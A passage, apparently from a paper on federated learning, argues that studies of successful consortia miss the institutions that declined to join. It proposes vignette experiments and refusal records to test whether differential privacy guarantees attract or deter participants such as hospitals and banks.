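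They would also miss the institutions that never came close to joining. Partners who trust one another have little need for protection from each other. Two banks that distrust each other may want secure aggregation and a small privacy budget before they even discuss a project, and neither would appear among the participants in a successful one. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees expected partners to stop relying on a trusted coordinator, and may have had such cases in mind.

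Asking institutions that declined to join would give better evidence. Researchers could show privacy officers and managers several versions of the same project, varying the privacy budget, the contract, the cost and the expected gain in accuracy, and see which changes altered their decisions. A consortium could also record why each candidate refused and whether offering differential privacy persuaded any of them to join. If most refusals came from large hospitals with little to gain, a guarantee that made the model less accurate could drive away more of them than it attracted.
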